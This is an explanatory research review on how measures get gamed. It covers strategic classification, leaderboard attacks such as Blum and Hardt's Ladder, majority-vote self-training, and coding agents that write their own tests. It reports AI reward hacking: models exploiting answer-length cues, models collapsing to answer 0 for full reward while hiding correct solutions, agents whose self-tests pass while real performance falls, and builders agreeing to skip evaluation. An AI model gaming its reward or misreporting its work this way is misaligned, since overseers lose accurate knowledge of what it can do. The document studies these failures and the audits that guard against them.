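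The penalty set the curvature of the loss, γ, at about 0.054, and β was at least 2. The convergence theorem therefore required ε to be below about 0.027, and of the values tested, only 0.01 was low enough. In a version with two features, retraining settled close to the optimal model when it converged.

The population and its outcomes are real, but people's response is a mild assumption. Everyone's features shift by the same amount, so any linear model still ranks people in the same order. A pass mark has a worse effect because only some people move. If the bank's pass mark is 65, applicants who started at 55 and 64 both end up with a score of 65, and the bank can no longer tell them apart.

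### Gaming and real improvement

The simulation rules out the possibility that people become better risks. Yet someone who pays off debts to impress a bank may really be more likely to repay the next loan. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by the effect on the outcome Y. The improvement that a rule f brings about is

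I(f) = average Y after people respond to f − average Y before.

A rule f encourages improvement if I(f), the average change in the true outcome when people adapt to the rule, is positive, and gaming if it is not. The paper's example is a software company that counts job applicants' contributions to open-source projects. If contributing teaches people to program, the rule produces better programmers. If contributing teaches them nothing and good programmers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise an applicant's score but not their skill. The company's past records could look the same in both cases.

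An outcome improves only when one of its causes changes. But a measure can reward improvement without using those causes, and Miller and colleagues give an example. Exams can work the same way. The mark doesn't cause knowledge, but exams still encourage study if studying is an easy way to raise the mark.

Let a be a student's extra study, which raises knowledge by a, and let b be the rise in the mark, which the student can also bring about through exam technique. The student wants to maximise b minus the cost. Suppose the cost is

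½(1.25a² + 1.25b² − 1.5ab).

The last term means that studying makes a higher mark easier to get. The student's best choice is then a = 0.75 and b = 1.25, so knowledge rises by 0.75. If the last term is +1.5ab instead, because study takes time away from exam technique, the mark rises just as much but knowledge falls by 0.75. With neither term, the student works only on technique and knowledge stays the same. The exam is identical in all three cases, so knowing how a measure works isn't enough to tell what it will encourage.

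Miller and colleagues also proved that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as finding out what causes what. Suppose a method could always produce such a rule or correctly report that none exists. Someone who wanted to know whether contributions cause skill could apply the method to a case where contributions are the only feature people can change. A rule that raises skill would exist only if contributions cause skill, so the result would answer the question. Records alone generally cannot answer it, so the designer needs experiments or further assumptions. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), some researchers use a series of published rules as indirect experiments, although these methods work only for predicting numerical outcomes.

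A benchmark for AI systems is in the same position as the exam. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions in a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question. It guesses the rest, so it scores 70%. The question writers tended to make the correct option the longest, and on the questions the model can't solve, the longest option is correct half the time. A model that learns to pick the longest option on those questions scores 80% without solving any more of them. Another model could reach the same score by learning to solve about 73% of the questions and guessing the rest.

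Training rewards both models equally, and a higher pass mark wouldn't separate them. Rewriting the options so that they are all the same length would, because the first model would fall back to 70% while the second stayed at 80%. This works because it changes the cue without affecting the skill. But somebody has to suspect the cue first, and a model may have found one that nobody has thought of.

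### Using the same test again and again

Hardt and colleagues argue against relying on secrecy to prevent gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Hidden test questions have the same weakness, since every score reveals a little about the answers.

A test set gives a fair estimate of a model's performance if the developer chose the model without using that set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when developers reuse a holdout set (data kept out of training) and let earlier results guide what they try next. The model then fits the chance features of that set, which is called adaptive overfitting.

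Some inflation occurs even without this guidance. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 1,000 questions and publishes only the best score. If every version has a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 72.7% on average. On new questions, that version would score about 70%.

Feedback makes much larger errors possible. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on leaderboards that requires no skill at the task. The attacker submits lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each list in the vote agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 400 random lists, the vote should score about 57%, compared with about 52% for the best single list, but it should still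 score about 50% on any other questions.

Blum and Hardt ran the attack on simulated data with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. They used the scoring method of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. The public score became more misleading as submissions increased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

### Giving less feedback

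Dwork and colleagues explain why short answers are safer. k bits of feedback can take at most 2ᵏ different values, so they can lead the developer to at most 2ᵏ different models. If the test set has probability p of being misleading about any given one of these models, the probability that it is misleading about the one the developer chooses is at most 2ᵏp.

If a model is chosen in advance, its score on a test of 10,000 questions has at most a 4 in 10²² chance of being off by more than five percentage points. After the developer has seen 50 pass-or-fail results from the test, the bound is still below one in a million. After 72 results, it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. An exact score out of 10,000 can carry about 13 bits, so six exact scores are enough to raise the bound above 1. The bound is a worst case, and a developer who isn't trying to exploit the scores will usually reduce the test's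 reliability by less.

Feedback carries even less information if nearly all the answers are the same. A record of 1,000 checks with no more than five failures takes only about 43 bits, because it only has to list which checks failed. An audit that returns only "pass" or "fail" relies on this fact.

Thresholdout, the reusable holdout algorithm from Dwork and colleagues, applies a similar idea to numerical scores. A developer submits a model, and the algorithm compares the model's average scores on the training data and the holdout. If the two are within a threshold, say one percentage point, it returns the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold.

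The noise ensures that no single record in the holdout has much effect on the answers, so the developer can't fit a model to particular records. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as not too many of them reveal overfitting. The guarantee therefore suits a developer whose models mostly generalise well, since a loop that overfits in every round would soon reach the limit on such questions.

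Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method for leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, it can publish only about 100 new scores, no matter how many submissions it receives. With 4,000 labels, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions could make an ordinary leaderboard's error about ten times as large, but raises the Ladder's worst-case error bound by about 13%. In the simulation, the Ladder stayed accurate to within normal random variation even when Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to it.

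This protection depends on each participant having one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If fifty copies of an agent share their scores, they are in effect one participant with fifty accounts.

Overfitting to leaderboards may be less common than the theory suggests. Blum and Hardt reanalysed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public labels than on the private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, but the difference was within random variation. The Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's method.

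Their explanation is that people who use a leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best already do what the Ladder enforces. This evidence comes from one competition among human teams, and Kaggle limits how often they can submit. An automated loop can make far more submissions, and if it keeps every edit that raises the score at all, it will keep many that raised it only by chance. Requiring a clear margin before keeping an edit would make the loop more like the Ladder, but would also reject some small, real improvements.

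None of these methods would catch the model that picks the longest option. They help a score accurately estimate performance on questions of the same kind, and new questions by the same writers would have the same flaw. Such questions expose a model that has memorised leaked answers, but not one that has learned their format. A developer therefore needs some questions from a different source, as well as fresh or carefully guarded ones from the original source.

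### Where the comparison with AI loops breaks down

Contestant weighs benefits against costs, whereas a training process has no such intentions. Selecting on results can still favour learners that exploit the measure without any intent, as the experiment by Krueger and colleagues showed. This kind of gaming is harder to recognise because there may be no plan or motive to find.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that the effort needed to game a measure can change. The bank could work out how far to raise its bar because each point had a known, fixed cost. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is the amount of training or search it takes to find a change that raises the score, and that amount can fall suddenly. An agent might need thousands of attempts to discover that a grader accepts any answer in a certain format, but after that it can use the trick with almost no further search.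 People also get better at gaming over time. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations.

The results of Perdomo and colleagues assume a fixed distribution map, though they don't require a particular cost function. A system that has learned a trick in round five may respond differently to the same test in round six, so a developer who measured the strength of the response early could badly underestimate how strong it later becomes.

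The comparison is weakest when the system under test also writes the test. In strategic classification, Jury moves first and wants an accurate result, and the right answer about each person is fixed before the game begins. If the bank's applicants could set the bar, they would set it at 0, and everyone would pass without paying anything. The social burden would be zero, but the bank could not tell from a pass who could repay a loan. Raising the bar by 1/c would not help, because the applicants would lower it again.

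## Models that supply their own labels and rewards

A language model that labels its own answers has much the same freedom as loan applicants who set their own bar, yet training on such labels often works well for a while. If a model attempts a maths problem 32 times, the final answer it reaches most often is more likely to be right than a single attempt. Training on majority vote turns this into a loop:

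1. The current model answers each question in a batch many times.
2. The commonest final answer to each question becomes its label.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An update makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model votes on the next batch.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making rewarded outputs more likely. No step checks answers against ones known to be correct.

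### How agreement can reach 100% while accuracy falls to zero

Suppose a model answers a question incorrectly with A 45% of the time, correctly with B 40% of the time, and with some other wrong answer 15% of the time. With enough samples, the vote goes to A. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer and leaves the other answers in the same proportion to each other.

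| Rounds of training | Agreement with the vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 28% |
| 2 | 77% | 17% |
| 3 | 87% | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The reward is the agreement, so a developer without the right answers would see only the middle column.

A model that always answers A is performatively stable, because all its votes go to A, every response earns the full reward, and training has nothing left to change. It is also performatively optimal, because its loss on its own labels is zero. The same is true of a model that always answers B. The reward is therefore a self-confirming metric for models that have settled on one answer, since it is 1 whether their accuracy is 0 or 1.

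Chance can decide which answer wins. With only 32 samples, the first vote would go to B about 38% of the time, and in this example one such vote would put B ahead. Two runs from the same model could then end with different answers and both receive a perfect reward.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of a model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. If this happens separately for each question, the final accuracy is the share of questions whose most likely answer was right at the start. Training therefore raises average accuracy only if that share is higher than the model's starting accuracy.

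For example, suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, it splits its answers 45/40/15 as above, so it is right 40% of the time. Training would raise its accuracy from 52% to 60%, but the model would never again solve any of those 40 questions. With 45 questions of the first kind and 55 of the second, accuracy would fall from 49% to 45%.

### Early gains and later collapse

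In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran this loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba. At each step, the model answered 16 questions 32 times each. The researchers tested it on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on.

When the training questions came from MATH (12,000 problems) or from past papers of the AIME, an American competition (919 problems), accuracy roughly doubled, matching the best result from training on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy also doubled at first, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on the true answers kept producing slow gains. The reward jumped as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Training for more than two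 passes over MATH led to a similar collapse.

This is worse than the question-by-question calculation predicts, because in that calculation the model keeps getting a question right if its majority answer is right. But a model can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question, and with thousands of questions that may be easier to learn than a separate answer to each. The model then also gets questions wrong that it used to get right.

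In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it gave 0 as the final answer to every problem, so every response matched the majority and earned the full reward. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then answered 0. When asked about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. In at least these two examples, the model could still solve the problem but had learned from the reward not to report the solution.

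Rahman and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the starting model. Of the models they tested, only those specialised in mathematics improved reliably with majority votes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. The researchers then trained the base version of the same Llama model further on mathematical text and on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After this preparation, it did learn from majority votes. Similar preparation with solutions that left out the reasoning didn't help.

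Other rewards that a model computes from its own output have the same weakness. Some methods reward confidence directly, for example by favouring responses in which the model gives each chosen word a high probability. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of method in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and found that they all strengthen the model's initial preferences. Performance rose and then collapsed with every method, and when it collapsed depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. They propose using the number of steps before collapse as a quick test of how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with known correct answers.

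### Ways to prevent or delay the collapse

The easiest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and monitored accuracy on them. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on these problems as on every test set, so stopping at that peak kept most of the gain. A small set of known answers makes it possible to detect the peak, which the model's own reward does not, however many unlabelled questions the loop uses.

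Two of their other remedies need no known answers. One is to train on the easiest third of the questions, which can be chosen as those where the model's answers agree most often. The model then kept improving through three passes over the data. The other is to collect the votes only once, from the original model. The labels then don't depend on the model in training, which removes the feedback. In the experiment, training was stable and accuracy was about the same as before. However, the labels keep all the original model's mistakes.

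Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, looked for labels that could improve without following the model too closely. Their first version has another model rephrase each question, then labels each wording with the majority answer to the other. The second takes its labels from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the model's past weights. Each step moves the teacher 1% of the way towards the current model at first, and 0.01% by the end. A third version combines the two.

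The table gives the percentage of problems Qwen3-8B-Base solved after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and AIME24 is the hardest of the four tests.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.8 | 72.4 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| True answers | 87.2 | 86.6 | 61.8 | 24.6 |
| Majority vote | 91.7 | 78.6 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
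| Rephrased questions | 88.0 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Slow teacher | 94.0 | 80.6 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Both | 92.3 | 81.6 | 53.8 | 17.7 |

Training with the slow teacher scored almost seven points higher on GSM8K than training on the true answers, but training with plain majority vote also scored higher. Every method in the comparison raised the model's score on that test from 28% to at least 77%, so the model probably already had most of the ability and only had to learn to use it reliably. On the other three tests, training on the true answers was clearly best.

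Rephrasing prevented collapse on MATH but not on DAPO. It makes some shortcuts harder, but a model can still give consistent answers across wordings by answering 0 to everything. Training with the slow teacher stayed stable on both. The accuracy of the teacher's labels rose steadily during training, whereas that of ordinary majority votes improved briefly and then fell almost to zero. When the researchers stopped updating the teacher, label accuracy barely changed and the GSM8K score fell from 94.0% to 88.4%.

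Even the slow teacher doesn't eliminate the bad stable point. If the model and its teacher both answered 0 to everything, every response would earn the full reward and neither would change. The teacher makes that point harder to reach, because a model that suddenly starts answering 0 loses its reward until the teacher also starts answering 0. The experiments ran for only a few hundred steps, so they don't show whether a much longer run would reach it.

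### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the calculation with answers A and B is wrong to treat each question separately. If questions were separate, training could at best make a model's single answers as accurate as its majority votes were at the start. They cite an experiment in which training on majority votes exceeded that limit and also raised the accuracy of the votes themselves, from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, so some information must have passed from one question to another.

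Their explanation is that training combines the effects of many questions. Each question in a batch produces a gradient, a direction in which to change the model's parameters. Training adds up these gradients and makes one change, which affects the answers to every question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the answers to its own question, and does serious damage only if it changes the parameters in the same direction as wrong labels on other questions.

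Unrelated errors largely cancel. Thirty of them add up to only about √30, or 5.5, times the size of one, whereas 30 errors in the same direction add up to the full 30. Wilson and colleagues turn this into a formula for R, the size of the misdirected part of the update compared with the update that true labels would give. If errors and correct gradients are typically the same size, it is

R² = ε[1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

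B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the fraction with wrong labels. ρₑ measures how closely the errors on different questions align, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. ρ_g is the same measure for the gradients from true labels.

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured in one model. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.22 with 256 questions and 0.08 with 2,560, and keeps shrinking as the batch grows. If the errors are as well aligned as the correct gradients, R is 0.35 with 256 questions and never falls below 0.3.

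They tested the argument on five Qwen and Llama models by calculating the updates that different labels would produce from the same responses. Majority-vote errors were almost unrelated across questions, and on average the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the update from the correct labels, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the full update made the right answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

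They also changed some of the true rewards, either at random or by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows how closely the direction of the resulting update matched that of the true update. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. Values slightly above 1 reflect estimation error.

| Share of rewards changed | At random | By the length rule |
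|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Rahman and colleagues found something similar in full training runs. They replaced true labels with the model's own most common wrong answer to each question. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, though Llama models got worse once half were wrong.

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps of 256 questions and tested it on 500 problems that had almost no overlap with the training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After training on majority votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would change by chance. Across all 500 problems, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, about nine-tenths of the 26.2-point gain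 from training on true answers. It raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote by only 2.6 points, about a quarter of the 9.9-point gain from true answers.

The method is justified only if the batch is large and varied and the model's mistakes are specific to each question. A misconception that affects many questions would violate the second condition. Going over the same questions many times is also risky, since small errors can build up. The votes should come from the current model, because labels from the original model were nearly as accurate but delivered much less of the right update. This counts against keeping the labels fixed from the start, although that had worked well for Shafayat and colleagues.

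The collapses are compatible with this argument. Early in training, each question tends to have its own wrong answer, and the errors cancel. Once the model starts to favour 0 everywhere, the errors add up instead, and larger batches no longer help. Small batches may cause this sooner. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions a step, whereas the shared signal began to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 questions in the main model that Wilson and colleagues studied. Small batches can't be the whole explanation, because majority voting also collapsed in the *Co-rewarding* experiments, which used 128 questions a step.

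Wilson and colleagues don't claim that the two kinds of training will continue to give similar results. Over the nine steps they compared, errors from successive steps were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their results explain why early gains are real but don't show how long the gains will last.

### When people choose what the next model learns from

Majority voting selects the responses that the model itself prefers. People can select instead, as when users post only the generated images they like and later models train on those images. *How much outside signal a loop needs* dealt with loops that train on unfiltered output. When the output is selected, each round of training also pushes the model in the same direction.

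Ferbach and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved that repeatedly retraining a model on selected samples of its own output drives it towards the highest reward available under the selectors' preferences. They also proved that the output loses its variety in the process.

Suppose a model produces ten kinds of image in equal numbers, one of them aeroplanes. People see two random images at a time and keep one, and they choose an aeroplane over anything else 60% of the time. If aeroplanes make up a share p of the output, their share of the next training set is

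p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = 1.2p − 0.2p².

With exact training, aeroplanes go from 10% of the output to 12% after one round, 43% after ten and 90% after 22. If people chose aeroplanes 90% of the time, the share would pass 90% in six rounds. The strength of the preference affects only the speed, so even a slight preference that would be harmless in a single round of selection eventually leads to a model that makes only aeroplanes.

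*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Aeroplanes were the most preferred class, and the model produced more and more of them. Mixing in real photographs moved its output back towards the original proportions.

In the calculation above, aeroplanes would stay at about 12% if half the training images were real, but would reach 55% if only a tenth were. Real data can therefore limit the effect of selection, but a small share may not be enough. The CIFAR-10 experiments also included malicious selectors, who chose images to push the model away from what users wanted. A limited amount of real data did not stop them.

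People's tastes may also change as they get used to what a model produces. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this case and identifies two dangers, a drift in the preferences themselves and a loss of variety. If preferences drift, even a model that satisfies its users perfectly may be far from what they wanted at the start, and a rising approval rate would not reveal this. (A learned judge that developers retrain along with the model raises a similar problem.)

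### Problems that a model sets for itself

A self-improving system can also generate its own questions. In R-Zero, as He, Zuo and colleagues describe it, one model proposes problems and another learns to solve them, with majority votes as labels. The proposer gets the highest reward when about half the solver's answers agree. This keeps the problems at a useful difficulty, since a solver learns little from problems it always or never gets right. The proposer also loses reward for repeating itself.

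But it also leads the proposer to choose problems on which the vote is less reliable. Shafayat and colleagues prevented collapse by keeping the questions with the most agreement instead. The solver's score on the proposer's problems is also a poor measure of progress. If the proposer works as intended, agreement stays near 50% however much the solver improves, because the problems get harder along with it. Only a fixed set of outside problems would show the improvement.

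Absolute Zero avoids relying on consensus by using problems about code. According to Shafayat and colleagues, a model invents programming problems of suitable difficulty and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the solutions. Suppose the problem is to say what a program prints when given 12. If most of the model's answers are 144 but the program prints 132, a majority-vote reward reinforces 144, while a reward based on execution reinforces 132. The model still influences its own training data by choosing the problems, but it can't change what a program prints by agreeing with itself. If it answered 0 to every problem, it would soon lose its reward unless it also learned to write programs that print 0.

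He, Zuo and colleagues found early evidence that rewards of this general kind avoid the usual collapse. They tested tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and performance kept improving where majority-vote methods had failed. Running a program shows what it prints. To check whether it does what its user needs, somebody has to decide which inputs to try and what the right outputs would be.

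## Agents that write their own tests

When an agent writes its own tests, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the code and the tests, as happened with the two-digit years. Several 2026 experiments measured the consequences by comparing agents' scores on their own tests with their scores on hidden tests.

### Perfect marks for losing at Pong

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari video games. Each run started with a weak program and a few tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the program, the tests and their results, then rewrote the program and the tests. The model's weights never changed, so any improvement had to come from the code.

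The researchers then ran the final program through 30 complete games that the model never saw, under conditions that differed from those in the model's own tests. For example, the game sometimes repeated the program's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

Guo and colleagues looked for what they call the verifier-deployment gap, in which an agent's self-score stays high while its performance on a sealed evaluation is low, falling or unable to recover. They don't reduce the gap to a single number, because that would hide whether a program never worked or worked at first and then got worse.

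All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the programs scored below random play. The table shows the programs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose self-score was 1.00 in every game, and the best program from any of the seven models.

| Game | Random play | Human | GPT-5.5's program | Best program | Best program's self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
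| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 19.1 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | −16.2 | 0.90 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 272 | 310 | 0.96 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 | 110 | 0.71 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 879 | 1,572 | 0.81 |

The best program had the lowest self-score of the seven in Ms. Pac-Man and the second lowest in Seaquest. Picking the program with the highest self-score would have been a poor strategy in both games.

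The count of 15 makes the programs look slightly worse than they were. Six lost every point at Pong, but random play does only 0.3 points better, so those programs had learned nothing rather than something harmful. Most of the other nine scored well below random play.

Guo and colleagues distinguish failure to discover a good program from failure to retain one. Most of the Pong runs are failures to discover. The model never found a useful program, but its tests passed anyway, so it had no signal to keep looking. A Breakout run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows a failure to retain. Its program scored 17.6 on the hidden evaluation, fell to 7.5 after later edits, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the pass rate on the model's own tests stayed close to 100% throughout. Failures to retain should be easier to prevent, since the loop already had a better program and overwrote it.

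### A limit on what the agent's own evidence can do

An agent with a poor test might hope to compensate by studying the results more carefully. Guo and colleagues derive a limit on how far this can go. Let P₊ be the distribution of everything the agent can see when an edit does no harm, and P₋ the distribution when the edit makes the program worse. A rule for accepting edits rejects a fraction α of the harmless ones and accepts a fraction β of the harmful ones. Whatever the rule,

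α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution in both cases and 1 if the evidence always shows which case is true.

The bound follows from the rule's acceptance probabilities, which are 1 − α for harmless edits and β for harmful ones. Acceptance depends on the visible evidence, so these two probabilities can differ by at most TV. Therefore 1 − α − β ≤ TV, which rearranges to the bound.

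If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one is 0.4 or more. Suppose the only useful evidence is whether all the tests pass, which happens for 60% of harmless edits and 40% of harmful ones. A rule that accepts an edit only when all its tests pass rejects 40% of the harmless edits and accepts 40% of the harmful ones. Easier tests might raise those pass rates to 95% and 75%. TV is still 0.2, but the rule now rejects only 5% of the harmless edits and accepts 75% of the harmful ones.

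In the extreme case of a self-confirming metric, every edit passes, whether good or bad. The pass mark then contributes nothing to the total variation distance (TV), and a rule based on it alone does no better than a coin toss.

The limit depends on TV, which Guo and colleagues did not measure. If an agent's self-written tests crash on most broken programs and run cleanly on most working ones, TV is high and the limit allows both errors to be small.

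More tests can also help, but only if they fail for different reasons. If an agent had nine sets of tests with independent errors, each passing 60% of harmless edits and 40% of harmful ones, a majority vote would cut both error rates from 40% to about 27%. If all nine sets rested on the same misunderstanding, the error rates would stay at 40%.

### A hidden audit

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose leaves the agent free to write tests but takes away their power to approve an edit. Before accepting a new program, the surrounding system plays both it and the current program through a fixed set of hidden games. If the current program scores b and the new one scores c, the system accepts the new one when

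c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|).

The last term allows small losses and is set by a minimum δ_min and a proportion ρ. After a larger loss, the system restores both the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its edit. The audit games are separate from the final evaluation games, so the loop cannot gradually adapt to the latter.

The slack lets losses accumulate, because each edit is compared with the current program and not with the best one so far. If ρ were 10%, ten edits in a row could each lose just under a tenth of the current score and still pass, leaving about 35% of the original score. Comparing each edit with the best accepted program as well would prevent this.

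In the main experiment on Breakout, the audit raised the average final score for all six models tested. Google's Gemini-3-Flash went from 7.9 to 30.0, about the human level. Two rules that relied on the agent's own tests did much worse. One allowed the agent to change its tests only by making them stricter, and the other required each program to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of the six models scored lower than they did with no protection. Neither rule checks whether the new program is worse than the one it replaces, and an agent can make its tests stricter without making them more relevant.

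That experiment didn't give every method the same number of attempts, so some of the audit's advantage could have come from extra search. A smaller experiment with four models fixed the number of edits each could propose. The table gives the averages.

| Protection | Final score | Drop from the best version reached | Edits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Gate using the agent's own tests | 13.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
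| Hidden audit | 15.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

All three methods reached similar peaks, so they differed almost entirely in what they kept. But the gate that used the agent's own tests achieved 6.2 of the 7.7 points of improvement. This is stronger evidence for keeping the old version when a new one looks worse than for using a hidden audit to judge the new one. In the main experiment, however, the same self-test gate was no better on average than no protection. With so few runs, it is hard to say how much the audit itself adds.

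Guo and colleagues also tried showing the agent the audit's numerical scores after a rejection. On Breakout, this lowered the average result for five of the six models and left the other unchanged. The largest drop, from 35.1 to 12.7, was for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. The size of that drop is very uncertain, because each average comes from only three runs and Doubao's three runs with hidden scores spanned 52 points. The theory of repeated test-set use does predict a drop, since a score gives the agent more information to fit than a yes or no.

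The audit can also be wrong. In a longer DeepSeek run, the system accepted an early edit because it raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but the edit lowered the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. The system then rejected all 19 later edits, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. This prevented further damage but also kept the earlier mistake in place. Playing more audit games would reduce errors from chance, but not errors from a systematic difference between the audit and the conditions the program will face.

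On three other games, the audit improved the final score in nine of 12 comparisons, made no difference in two and lowered it slightly in one. In the two unchanged cases, the programs lost every point at Pong, so the audit had no good program to keep from being overwritten.

### Agents that build business software

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a realistic job, building AI agents for businesses. The seven tasks include checking supplier invoices against contracts and handling airline bookings. The model interviews a simulated client, explores the client's systems and writes the agent. It also writes an evaluation, with its own test cases and scoring rules, and uses it to improve the agent until the score is nearly perfect or the budget runs out.

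The benchmark then tests the finished agent on cases the builder never saw. To keep these cases hidden, the researchers shut down the builder's environment before starting the one that holds the test data. Otherwise, a background process the builder had left running might have reached the data.

In 86 of 132 builds, or 65%, the agent scored at least 99% on the builder's evaluation. Reaching that score took 2.5 evaluations on average. In 26 builds, the agent scored that high on the first evaluation, which left almost no room for the score to improve.

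The evaluations were small, with a median of 7.5 cases, but size alone is unlikely to explain this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote eight cases, and ten of its 21 builds reached 99% at the first evaluation. Its builds averaged 54% on the held-out tests. An agent that handles 60% of cases correctly would pass all eight representative pass-or-fail cases less than 2% of the time. Some tasks give partial credit, so the comparison is rough, but the builder's cases were probably much easier than the held-out ones.

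Stronger models reached near-perfect self-scores more often than weaker ones, perhaps only because they build better agents. GPT-5.5 is a clear exception to that explanation. It reached near-perfect self-scores in 86% of its builds, more than any other model, but averaged only 24% on the held-out tests. Claude Opus 5 reached them in 71% of its builds and averaged 58% on the held-out tests.

The cases may have been too easy partly because the builders did not know what to test. The client reveals many requirements only when asked, and the best model uncovered 65% of them, compared with 83% for human participants. In the invoice task, the practice data contain no examples of several kinds of error, so a builder that never asks about them will probably leave them out of both the agent and the evaluation. Two Claude models scored 7 to 20 points higher on the benchmark's main measure when given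 the full requirements at the start, but the researchers didn't test whether these gains exceeded the normal variation between builds.

Builders also gave up testing too easily. In separate trials, when a simulated client suggested skipping the evaluation, the builder agreed in all six cases that the researchers could score.

### A self-score that points the right way

Saturated evaluations cannot show whether a change helped. To see how informative unsaturated ones were, Srivastava and colleagues ran the held-out tests on successive versions of the agents from 13 Opus 4.8 builds whose self-scores could still rise. On average, the self-score rose by 16.9 points per build, while the held-out score rose by only 3.2. In the invoice task, one change raised the self-score by 54.9 points but did not change the held-out score.

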